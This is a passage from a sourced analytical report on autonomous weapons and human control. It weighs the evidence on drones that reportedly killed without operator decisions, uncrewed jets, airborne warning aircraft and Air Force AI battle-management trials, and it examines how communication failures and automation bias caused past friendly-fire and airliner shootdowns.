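This is weaker than most headlines suggested. The word "or" leaves open which weapon was used in any particular attack, and the sentence about data links describes how the munitions were set up, not what any of them did. According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, the remains of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, but it is unclear who had used it. The wreckage is evidence that the weapon was there, but it doesn't show whether an operator was steering it, since the Kargu-2 has both manual and autonomous modes.

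It is also uncertain whether anyone died. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at West Point, both note that the panel's report implied deaths without confirming them. The manufacturer disputes the panel's description, and its promotional videos show an operator choosing the target before the drone dives. A Kargu-2 may have attacked people in Libya without a human decision, but the published evidence is far from establishing that it did.

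### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

A much more explicit claim appeared on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He described a test of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. He said the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets by itself. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes him as saying that "whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead".

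If this is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons under any of the definitions in the first section. People chose the area and time of the attack, and software selected and attacked the targets. Human control depended almost entirely on knowing who was in the area, because the drones would apparently attack anyone they found, including a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

The only evidence, however, is Kokhanovskyy's word. He spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treats the story as a manufacturer's claim, which seems right. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and no footage, wreckage or software appears to be public. The drones reportedly cut their communications before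 they began searching, so proof of the deaths would have to come from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone overhead or soldiers who later reached the site.

Accounts also differ on the losses and give only a vague date. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two Russian soldiers killed, while dev.ua relays a claim of several soldiers and a truck. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice of the original article, dates the test only to "two years ago". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around mid-2024, but that may simply be June 2026 minus two years.

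Kokhanovskyy had a commercial reason to make the drones sound formidable. But the claim is awkward for Ukraine, whose rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and everything it describes was technically possible in 2024. Software that detects people and vehicles on video was widely available by then, and this test hardly required the software to tell one kind of person from another. The story is plausible, but the evidence is far too weak to call it the first proven killing by an autonomous drone.

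### Russian drones without a radio link

Captured drones provide better evidence because investigators can take them apart. Ukrainian analysts did so with the V2U, a Russian winged drone that comes in attack and reconnaissance versions. The ones they recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems that could connect them to an operator, but those from October and November had no communication equipment. CSIS concludes from this change, the onboard computing and the drones' behaviour that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

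The later drones had no modem, so nobody could steer them or call them off. They still may not have chosen their own targets, because a drone without a link can fly to stored coordinates, as many cruise missiles do. The evidence that they did choose targets is their software, which CSIS reports can recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, and what they did in the air.

In the most striking incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS presents this as the drones selecting a target as a group. But it happened before the modems disappeared from the drones, so an operator may have been able to redirect them. The best physical evidence of autonomy comes from several months later.

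The best-documented deaths are those of three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died when a Molniya exploded near a petrol station. The *New York Times* reported in August that software alone had guided the drone, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists what they found:

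- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones contained small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each.
- One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see its stored images of the terrain and code for the kinds of target it should recognise and attack.

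Sources outside the Ukrainian government support some of this. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed the computers. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but denied selling it in Russia and said that resellers offer it widely. Ukrainian experts had found similar wreckage before the attack.

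The weakest part of the evidence is the connection between these drones and the deaths. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article, and the two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode. It is reasonable to infer that drones from the same waves of attacks worked the same way. But the code comes from one side in the war, and independent experts would need to examine it, ideally using a copy from the fatal drone, to settle what that drone was doing.

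Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, people may have selected the target and software only where to hit it, much as the Naval Strike Missile selects a point on a ship. The Insider reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software looked for propane tanks. The case for human selection is weaker if the drone could have attacked a different kind of object, or a tank somewhere else, after failing to detect a propane tank at the station. The public descriptions don't show whether its code allowed this.

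The drone also never reached a tank. It failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there, so the immediate cause of the deaths was apparently a flight error rather than a misreading of the camera image. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building, or might have flown into the petrol station and killed more people. Humans put civilians in danger by deciding to attack a petrol station in a city.

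Experts still have good reason to treat the attack as a milestone. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports the view that these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Bondar's think tank had already mentioned civilian casualties from V2Us, but casualties can include the wounded, so the statements may not conflict.

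The Molniya is a cheap drone whose standard software only follows an object that a person has marked. Some versions now appear to find objects for themselves, and Ukraine says Russia has been testing them over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. If that is right, the ability to choose targets is no longer limited to a rare, specialised drone.

### When is a group of drones a swarm?

The word "swarm" is most useful when it means a group of drones that adjust to one another, for example by dividing up targets or filling the gap when one is lost. Journalists often use it for any large number of drones. Ten drones that search the same field separately may be just as dangerous, but they are not a swarm in the narrower sense, and the published accounts of the Bakhmut test do not establish that its ten quadcopters coordinated.

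Swarms appeal to armies mainly because they need fewer operators. One person could supervise a group instead of flying a single drone, and the group could carry on if jamming cut the operator off. Drones can coordinate with each other without choosing their own targets. Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a design in which an operator plans the mission and designates the targets, while software flies the drones, assigns them tasks and picks a new leader if the lead drone is shot down. A person still performs the critical function of selecting targets, but for many weapons at once.

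Kronshtadt also advertised a swarm in which a jet would direct up to ten small drones, but the jet was still in development as of 2024. CSIS found no confirmation in its interviews with Ukrainian soldiers that a swarm of this type had been used in combat. Because Russia has been willing to try unfinished systems at the front, CSIS infers that the swarm never got beyond the concept stage. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

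The V2U is a better candidate. Six or seven of them have reportedly flown in a staggered formation, scattered when air defences hit one, and regrouped, seemingly without continuous radio contact. One explanation, which CSIS calls an inference, is that each drone tracks its neighbours by using its camera to recognise markings painted on their wings. The markings are real, but they could have other purposes, such as helping Russian troops recognise their own drones.

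If drones do coordinate by sight, neither jamming nor the people who launched them can break up the group. One false label can also misdirect the whole group, as with the shells that follow a leader. Seven V2Us reportedly circled a crowd of civilians before attacking, which would be an extreme example of this if no operator was involved.

### Larger aircraft: flying is not the same as firing

The difference between autonomous flight and autonomous use of weapons is easier to see in larger uncrewed aircraft. In 2023, for example, software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one over California. The software manoeuvred for a shot as a fighter pilot would, but its aircraft carried safety pilots and no live weapons.

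The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry extra missiles or sensors. The first two models, from General Atomics and Anduril, made their first flights in August and October 2025. They need a good deal of autonomy because a fighter pilot can't steer two or three other jets by hand while flying their own. The pilot gives a general instruction, such as to search an area ahead, and the software works out how to fly the jet to carry it out.

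Software may do more of the sensing and coordination, but a person is meant to keep the final decision to use force. Small Wars Journal describes the programme's approach as "compliance by design", in which engineers build legal and operational limits into the system from the start. Human approval is still a policy requirement rather than a physical limit. The aircraft can find and track a target and carry a homing missile, so a later software update could conceivably remove the pause for approval without any visible change to the jet.

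The Turkish company Baykar designed the Kizilelma, an uncrewed jet, to carry out many of the missions of a crewed fighter, including attacks on other aircraft. In November 2025 it shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. The test showed that an uncrewed aircraft can complete an air-to-air attack, with its own radar tracking the target and the missile homing on it. A person on the ground could have selected the target and authorised the launch, and the missile would have flown the same way, so the test does not show that software decided to fire.

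To judge how autonomous such an aircraft's weapons are, we would need to know what it is allowed to do after it loses contact with people. It could return home, keep flying and collecting information, or keep attacking. A small one-way drone can't return, so it is wasted if it doesn't attack. A reusable jet can break off and fly again the next day, so its owners have much less reason to let it choose targets on its own.

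That advantage may disappear in a war against an enemy who jams well. Uncrewed jets that turn back whenever they lose contact would be of little use over a heavily defended coast, so commanders would be under pressure to authorise attacks in advance against certain kinds of target in certain areas. Attacks on enemy aircraft over open sea would be the easiest to justify because few civilians are there, although airliners and neutral aircraft fly there too. Neither the American nor the Turkish government has published the rules its jets will follow when the link fails, and a successful test flight doesn't show what those rules are.

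## What does autonomy change in airborne warning aircraft?

A weapon can attack only a target that somebody or something has found, and over long distances airborne warning aircraft often find it. The best known is the American E-3 Sentry, a converted Boeing 707 airliner with a rotating radar dome 9.1 metres across, according to the US Air Force fact sheet *E-3 Sentry* (2025). Software already helps the crews watch the sky, and the US Air Force is testing software that helps them direct the fighting. Some officials hope to replace the large crewed aircraft, mainly because enemies have learned to destroy them.

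### Why radars fly

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. A missile that flies low therefore stays below the horizon until it is close to a radar on the ground. The greatest distance at which a radar can see an object is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres.

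The formula comes from Pythagoras' theorem. A straight line from height h touches the surface of a sphere of radius R at a distance of about √(2Rh), which for the Earth is 3.57√h kilometres, with h in metres. The lower atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, so they reach a little farther. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger, which raises 3.57 to 4.12. The longest line of sight between the radar and the missile is the sum of their horizon distances.

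The table shows the result for an object 50 metres above the sea that heads straight for the radar. The missile flies at 250 metres a second and the slow drone at 50.

| Radar's position | Horizon | Warning of the missile | Warning of the slow drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m mast | 48 km | 3 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 500 m mountain | 121 km | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Aircraft at 6,000 m | 348 km | 23 minutes | 1 hour 56 minutes |
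| Aircraft at 9,000 m | 420 km | 28 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Raising a radar on a taller mast is a poor substitute for putting it on an aircraft, because the distance to the radar horizon grows only with the square root of the radar's height. Raising the mast from 20 to 40 metres adds less than 8 kilometres.

These figures are upper limits. The echo from a target weakens with the fourth power of its distance, so a radar needs 16 times the power to detect the same object twice as far away. A small missile may be too faint to detect at 420 kilometres. A radar pointed downwards also receives echoes from the ground and the waves. Software filters out most of this clutter by using the change in frequency that movement causes, but a slow drone above a motorway moves about as fast as the cars, so the filter may not distinguish between them.

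The extra minutes of warning determine which defences can respond. CNAS's *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that fighters waiting on the ground in the United States would struggle to take off and intercept a cruise missile without several minutes of warning. With three minutes, the defence depends almost entirely on missiles and guns near the target.

### Watching and directing

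CNAS distinguishes battle management from airborne sensing, which means detecting, identifying and tracking possible threats. The same aircraft usually does both. The E-7 Wedgetail, which several air forces have chosen to replace the E-3, can carry up to 19 specialists to do this work.

When two radars detect a contact 300 kilometres away, they may report it in slightly different places, so software first has to work out whether they have seen one aircraft or two, a process called track fusion. A real threat disappears from the screen if the software merges two aircraft into one, and a false threat appears if it fails to merge two reports of the same aircraft.

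The software then tries to identify the contact. It can check for a coded reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder, compare the route with civilian flight plans, and assess speed, height and radio emissions. None of these is conclusive, since a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder and an airliner may be off course. Even rare errors add up in busy airspace. If software sorted 2,000 civilian flights a day and labelled one in 10,000 as hostile, it would make that mistake about once every five days.

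The next step is to rank the threats. A missile four minutes from a city matters more than a reconnaissance drone that is flying away, but the ranking also reflects what commanders most want to protect. Finally, someone must assign fighters and missile batteries to the threats, while keeping some in reserve and enough fuel in the air. Software can propose these assignments for a person to approve, or send them out itself.

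Software has done much of the sensing in airborne warning aircraft for decades, because nobody could follow hundreds of radar contacts by hand. Letting software assign interceptors, instead of only proposing assignments, is a more serious step. An operator who accepts a fused track relies on software for an object's location, but one who lets it assign interceptors also lets it decide what somebody should attack.

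### How an unarmed aircraft can contribute to a killing

In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of the E-3 warning aircraft controlling the airspace had tracked the helicopters as friendly earlier in the flight but did not warn the fighter pilots. The pilots' electronic checks did not identify the helicopters as friendly. The pilots flew past for a look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired.

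The E-3's crew neither fired on those helicopters nor ordered the attack, but they contributed to the deaths because the pilots relied on them to know who else was in the area. The influence is more direct when a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, because the pilot may never see the target and may depend on the warning aircraft to identify it as hostile.

Software might well have prevented the 1994 deaths, since a computer could have kept the friendly label attached to the helicopters and sounded an alarm when the fighters approached. But the same system would spread a wrong label to every aircraft on the network within seconds. In 1994 the pilots had a chance to catch the error by looking at the helicopters. If a warning aircraft assigns a target to an uncrewed jet, there may be no one who can see the target, so the person who approves the assignment has to catch the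 mistake from a symbol on a screen.

### What the DASH experiments found

The US Air Force has tested software for battle management in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military coding team built tools during the experiments, and the organisers compared the results with those of professional air battle managers working without the tools. Each of the three rounds in 2025 covered a different part of the job.

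| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July–August 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for a given object | Choose the best available weapon system for an identified target | Draft complete plans, including routes, fuel, timing and support |
| Software teams | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
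| Operators | US, Canadian | US Air Force crews | US, Canadian, British |
| Speed | Average decision time fell seven-fold | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes for people | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Usable plans | Three times as many valid solutions with the tools | 70% valid in one case | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| Errors | About as many as people made | About as many as people made, by the official account; a general said some plans wouldn't work | Fewer for at least one tool than for people; organisers saw no invented facts |

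*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force article, reports that in the first round battle managers worked through one combat scenario unaided and then similar ones with the new tools. The scenarios differed so that people could not repeat their answers. But the unaided run always came first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, though a seven-fold gain is probably too large for practice alone to explain.

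In the second round, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. A computer can easily produce many solutions, since there are 3.6 million ways to pair ten weapons with ten targets, but a commander needs only a few good ones. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours.

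Many of those solutions may also have been invalid. The Department of War reports that in one case, one change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If those rates applied to 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid before the change and fewer than 600 after it. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude called for a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the plans were viable.

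The mistakes were subtle. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that some plans used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, although cloud can hide a target's heat from the seeker. To catch that error, a reviewer would have to check the weapon against the forecast, and would have little time to do so if plans arrived every second.

Software outperformed people most clearly in the third round. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. But this compares the best of several tools with people in general, and the best human team may have done much better than 48%.

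The conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training. Air Force specialists had to deal with problems at sea, in space and in cyberspace, under stress, after reading about 20 pages of new material. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software was given the same problems without the stress, and the company behind the best tool had first tidied the briefing data so the tool could use it.

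Weather is a more serious gap. It caused the known errors in the second round, but the third round's simulation did not fully include it. Organisers introduced some effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to avoid sending heat-seeking weapons into cloud.

The Air Force, which wants the programme to succeed, designed the scenarios, scored the plans and announced the results. The official accounts do not give the number of plans it scored or its criteria for a valid one. No enemy was trying to deceive the tools. DASH is good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people, but much weaker evidence that those plans would be better in a war. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of the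 process.

The next experiment, in May 2026, joined the three functions by having tools from different companies pass their results to one another through a common software framework (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one team's impression, and the operators weren't independent judges because they spent the event helping developers improve the tools. A further round in July 2026 included rules of engagement that changed during the scenario, but *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no performance figures.

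Ohlund says the computers should prepare a "menu of decisions" for the right commander. A person then makes the final choice, but the software has already discarded most of the options. If it has wrongly ruled out waiting for a better look, the commander may not know that waiting was possible. The commander may also defer too readily to the software's first choice, which the next section discusses.

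### Losses in the air and on the ground

A long-range radar has to transmit, so the aircraft carrying it reveals itself to enemies far away. The aircraft is also large, slow and vital to other forces' operations. CNAS expects Chinese forces to try to destroy American warning aircraft in flight and on the runway, and reports that Chinese fighters carry missiles that could hit one from well over 160 kilometres away.

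Russia has already lost aircraft of this kind. Ukraine said it shot down an A-50, the Russian counterpart of the E-3, over the Sea of Azov in January 2024, and another over southern Russia that February. Moscow didn't confirm that Ukrainian fire had brought down either one, and some Russian commentators blamed their own air defences. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck two more on the ground, although both may already have been out of service. Russia probably had fewer than ten usable A-50s before these losses. Each carries a crew of about 15, who take years to train.

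The United States lost the use of an E-3 on 27 March 2026, during its war with Iran, when Iranian missiles and drones hit Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The attack injured at least ten American service members and struck several aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key E-3 AWACS Damaged in Iranian Attack on Saudi Air Base* and Defense News' *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (2026) describe the E-3 as damaged, but Rogoway (2026), in *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike*, judges from photographs that it was a total loss.

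Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, declined to comment. The Congressional Research Service's count in May 2026 included an E-3, but Militarnyi's *US Lost at Least 42 Aircraft in Iran Operation* describes the aircraft on that list only as lost or damaged, so the count doesn't establish whether the E-3 was destroyed. The photographs show the rear of the fuselage burned out, and engineers would be unlikely to rebuild an aircraft that old after such a fire, so "destroyed" is the better description.

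Rogoway puts the fleet at 16 aircraft before the strike, with far fewer ready to fly at any one time. Six had gone to the Middle East before the war. Losing one therefore mattered more than its one-sixteenth share of the fleet suggests. Iran also hit radars on the ground. According to Defense News, in the first days of the war it apparently destroyed one in Jordan that guided an American missile-defence battery. Without that radar, the battery could not search for targets by itself.

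An air force can protect its warning aircraft by keeping them farther back, but this reduces warning time. If the aircraft in the first table moves back 200 kilometres, it covers 200 kilometres less of the enemy's side, and the forces it protects lose about 13 of their 28 minutes of warning.

The Saudi strike is a weaker argument for removing crews than the A-50 losses are. The E-3 was parked on a taxiway, where an uncrewed aircraft would have burned too. Shelters, better air defences, or a larger number of cheaper aircraft spread over more bases would have helped.

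### Pods, satellites and fighters

Before these losses, many American officials had hoped the E-3 would be the last large warning aircraft they bought. *US Air Force Request for Funds to Buy E-7*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, describes a plan to replace it with sensors on drones and combat aircraft, which would be cheaper and less vulnerable. The Advanced Battle Management System, the programme that later ran DASH, was supposed to combine the sensors' data.

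The MQ-9B, a large propeller-driven drone that usually carries cameras and weapons, comes closest to doing the surveillance work of an E-3. It first flew with radar pods on 19 May 2026, according to its maker, GA-ASI (2026). The Swedish company Saab supplies the radar. D'Urso (2026) reports in *GA-ASI and Saab Test AEW Payload on MQ-9B* that in later tests the radar tracked several ships and aircraft at once, including airliners and fighters acting as the enemy.

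All of this evidence comes from the two companies that want to sell the system. They describe the ranges only as "long", and airliners are much easier to detect than a small missile just above the waves. Still, the tests show that a drone can carry a useful warning radar, but not that it can manage a battle. GA-ASI calls the MQ-9B "remotely piloted", and people elsewhere still have to interpret the radar picture and direct fighters.

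Satellites would solve the horizon problem almost completely, and enemy fighters couldn't reach them. But a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view, so watching one place continuously takes many of them. The data then has to reach someone who can use it, which CNAS says can take several minutes or more. In five minutes, the missile in the first table flies 75 kilometres. A larger constellation with faster links would shorten the delay, but the US Space Force doesn't expect even a first version until the 2030s, and its officials say aircraft will still be needed to track other aircraft.

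Satellites are also vulnerable, since China and Russia have missiles that can reach them and ground-based lasers and jammers that can disrupt them. An attack on a radar satellite might be easier to order than one on an aircraft with 20 people aboard, and it could damage both sides' warning systems if the debris spread.

Fighters are a third possibility, because a modern one already has a good radar and a data link. According to CNAS, a fighter can see 160 to 320 kilometres in a fixed direction, while a dedicated aircraft can see several hundred miles all round. The pilot is also busy flying and trying to survive. Software such as the DASH tools could reduce that workload by sorting contacts and suggesting tasks, but it can't extend the range of a small radar.

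China is developing both crewed and uncrewed warning aircraft. Its main crewed type is the KJ-500, and in September 2025 its navy showed the smaller KJ-600 taking off from the aircraft carrier Fujian. Photographs of a larger aircraft, which analysts call the KJ-3000, appeared in late 2024. A Chinese state company exhibited a small radar drone, the JY-300, in 2018, and images of a large twin-bodied drone known as Divine Eagle have circulated since about 2015. There is little public evidence that either drone is in regular service, or that its onboard software does more than collect data. China has long prepared to shoot down American warning aircraft, so its continued investment in crewed ones suggests it considers them worth the risk.

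### Should the crew stay?

CNAS argues that they should. It says satellites and ground stations can supply information, but only a dedicated crew near the fighting has both a wide view and the time to direct everyone else. It cites the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, where crews of carrier-based E-2 Hawkeyes coordinated the defence against Houthi missiles and drones. It also thinks the danger is manageable because fighters or uncrewed jets could escort the warning aircraft, which would fly forward only briefly to support particular attacks.

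That last suggestion has a drawback CNAS doesn't dwell on. A crew that flies forward for two hours provides 28 minutes of warning during that time and much less for the rest of the day. This suits an air force that chooses when to attack better than one that has to defend a base around the clock.

The case for dispersed, uncrewed sensing is that no single loss would blind the force, but its strength depends on how many drones the force has. Suppose a crewed aircraft has an 80% chance of surviving a dangerous mission. Small drones each have a 50% chance, and because their radars have half the range, it takes at least four to cover the same area. With eight drones, the chance that at least four survive is 64%, lower than the crewed aircraft's 80%. With 12, it is 93%. These figures are invented, but they show why this approach works only if the drones are cheap enough to buy and lose in large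 numbers.

The calculation also assumes that the drones fail independently. If one jammer cuts all their links, or all of them run software with the same flaw, 12 drones may be no safer than one. Crewed aircraft also use the same radars and software as each other, but their crews can sometimes notice that what the screens show makes no sense.

Governments have mostly kept buying crewed aircraft. The Pentagon tried to cancel its E-7s in 2025 in favour of satellites and a few E-2s, but in June 2026 the House of Representatives backed $1.55 billion to revive the programme (Scanlon, 2026, *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye*). By August the Air Force was looking for companies to build E-7 training equipment (Singsit, 2026, *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers*). In July, a group of NATO allies chose up to ten crewed Saab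 GlobalEyes to replace the alliance's E-3s (D'Urso, 2026, *NATO Selects Saab GlobalEye to Replace E-3 AWACS Fleet*). These decisions support CNAS's view for the next decade or so. They are weaker evidence about the 2040s, because an air force with worn-out E-3s has to buy something that already works.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since CNAS also wants more AI and uncrewed sensors to support the crews. A crewed aircraft could stay back while radar drones fly ahead. By the same horizon formula, two aircraft at 9,000 metres can have a clear line of sight at a distance of almost 800 kilometres, so the drones could recover the lost warning time without a satellite link.

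Jamming could still cut a radar drone off from the crew. The drone could then keep sending its tracks to nearby fighters, whose pilots would decide what to do with them. This would preserve human control but make the defence less coordinated, so two pilots might chase the same missile while nobody chased the next one. If commanders let the drone assign targets as well, the defence would be better coordinated. But if it assigned them to uncrewed jets with permission to fire, one wrong label could lead to an attack on an airliner that no person had chosen or had a chance to stop.

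## How do people lose control of these systems?

Misidentification has already led American crews to shoot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft. In the best-documented cases, people were in or on the loop, and investigators found several causes at once. Each cause has its own remedy, so this section covers them separately before explaining how they combine.

### Broken links

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A radio link often carries both the information and the order to stop. If the link fails, people may not know about a mistake and couldn't correct it if they did. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no antennas, so nobody could have called them off.

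People can also lose control when communication links between friendly forces are poor. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery, which defends against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew knew little about nearby aircraft.

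The Patriot battery's software classified the descending Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery checked for the coded reply that friendly aircraft send and got none, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler check. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

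*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on Patriot's side. The British account is more useful because transponders had failed before. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the coded-reply system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises.

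Backup links and a rule for what a weapon does when it loses contact are obvious remedies, but a crew may not know that a link has failed. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's data link had been failing for weeks, and that the sailors on duty didn't know their identification system wasn't working. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting the type of combat software the ship uses.

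### Too little time to judge

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, the most advanced air-defence system in the world. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and flew toward the ship. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

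The ship's tapes recorded something quite different from what its crew reported. The comparison below draws on the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and *The Fog of War* (2018) by Cox, the director of the Navy's history office.

| | What the ship's systems showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, to about 13,500 feet | Descending toward the ship |
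| Speed | About 360 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Transponder | A code type that civilian aircraft use | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Route | Inside the airliners' corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Turning off the route to attack |

The F-14 label probably came from a real military signal. An operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner with it, and it may have picked up a fighter on the ground. A sailor looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones.

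There are two main explanations for the error about height. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already convinced of an attack rejects data that don't fit. Cox points to the computer, which had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got a correct answer about the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vincennes Incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also treats swapped numbers as one possible explanation. Both explanations could be true, but the first calls for stress training and the second for a better numbering system.

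Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute left once it came within ten miles. An officer advising him relied on what colleagues were shouting, though he could have seen the true height on the console in front of him. The wrong height also appeared in the first public account, in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described the airliner as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

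The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the error mattered. The head of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, since the aircraft was approaching, hadn't answered warnings and had come from a military airfield. Local instructions also told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so they had to presume an aircraft was hostile until they had evidence that it was harmless. Central Command ordered that instruction corrected.

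The Navy also changed its displays, and the chairman wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This was sensible, because it helped a busy captain see the most important fact, but it didn't give him more time. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so detecting it ten miles farther out would have gained him less than two minutes.

Waiting is another remedy. The British board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. How long to wait therefore depends on how likely a real attack is, which is hard to judge during a battle.

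### Deference to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking it against other evidence. The Army had encouraged this in its Patriot crews by teaching them to react quickly and trust the system. The crews had also practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing concluded that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied.

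John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. An Army general described the job to Hawley as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

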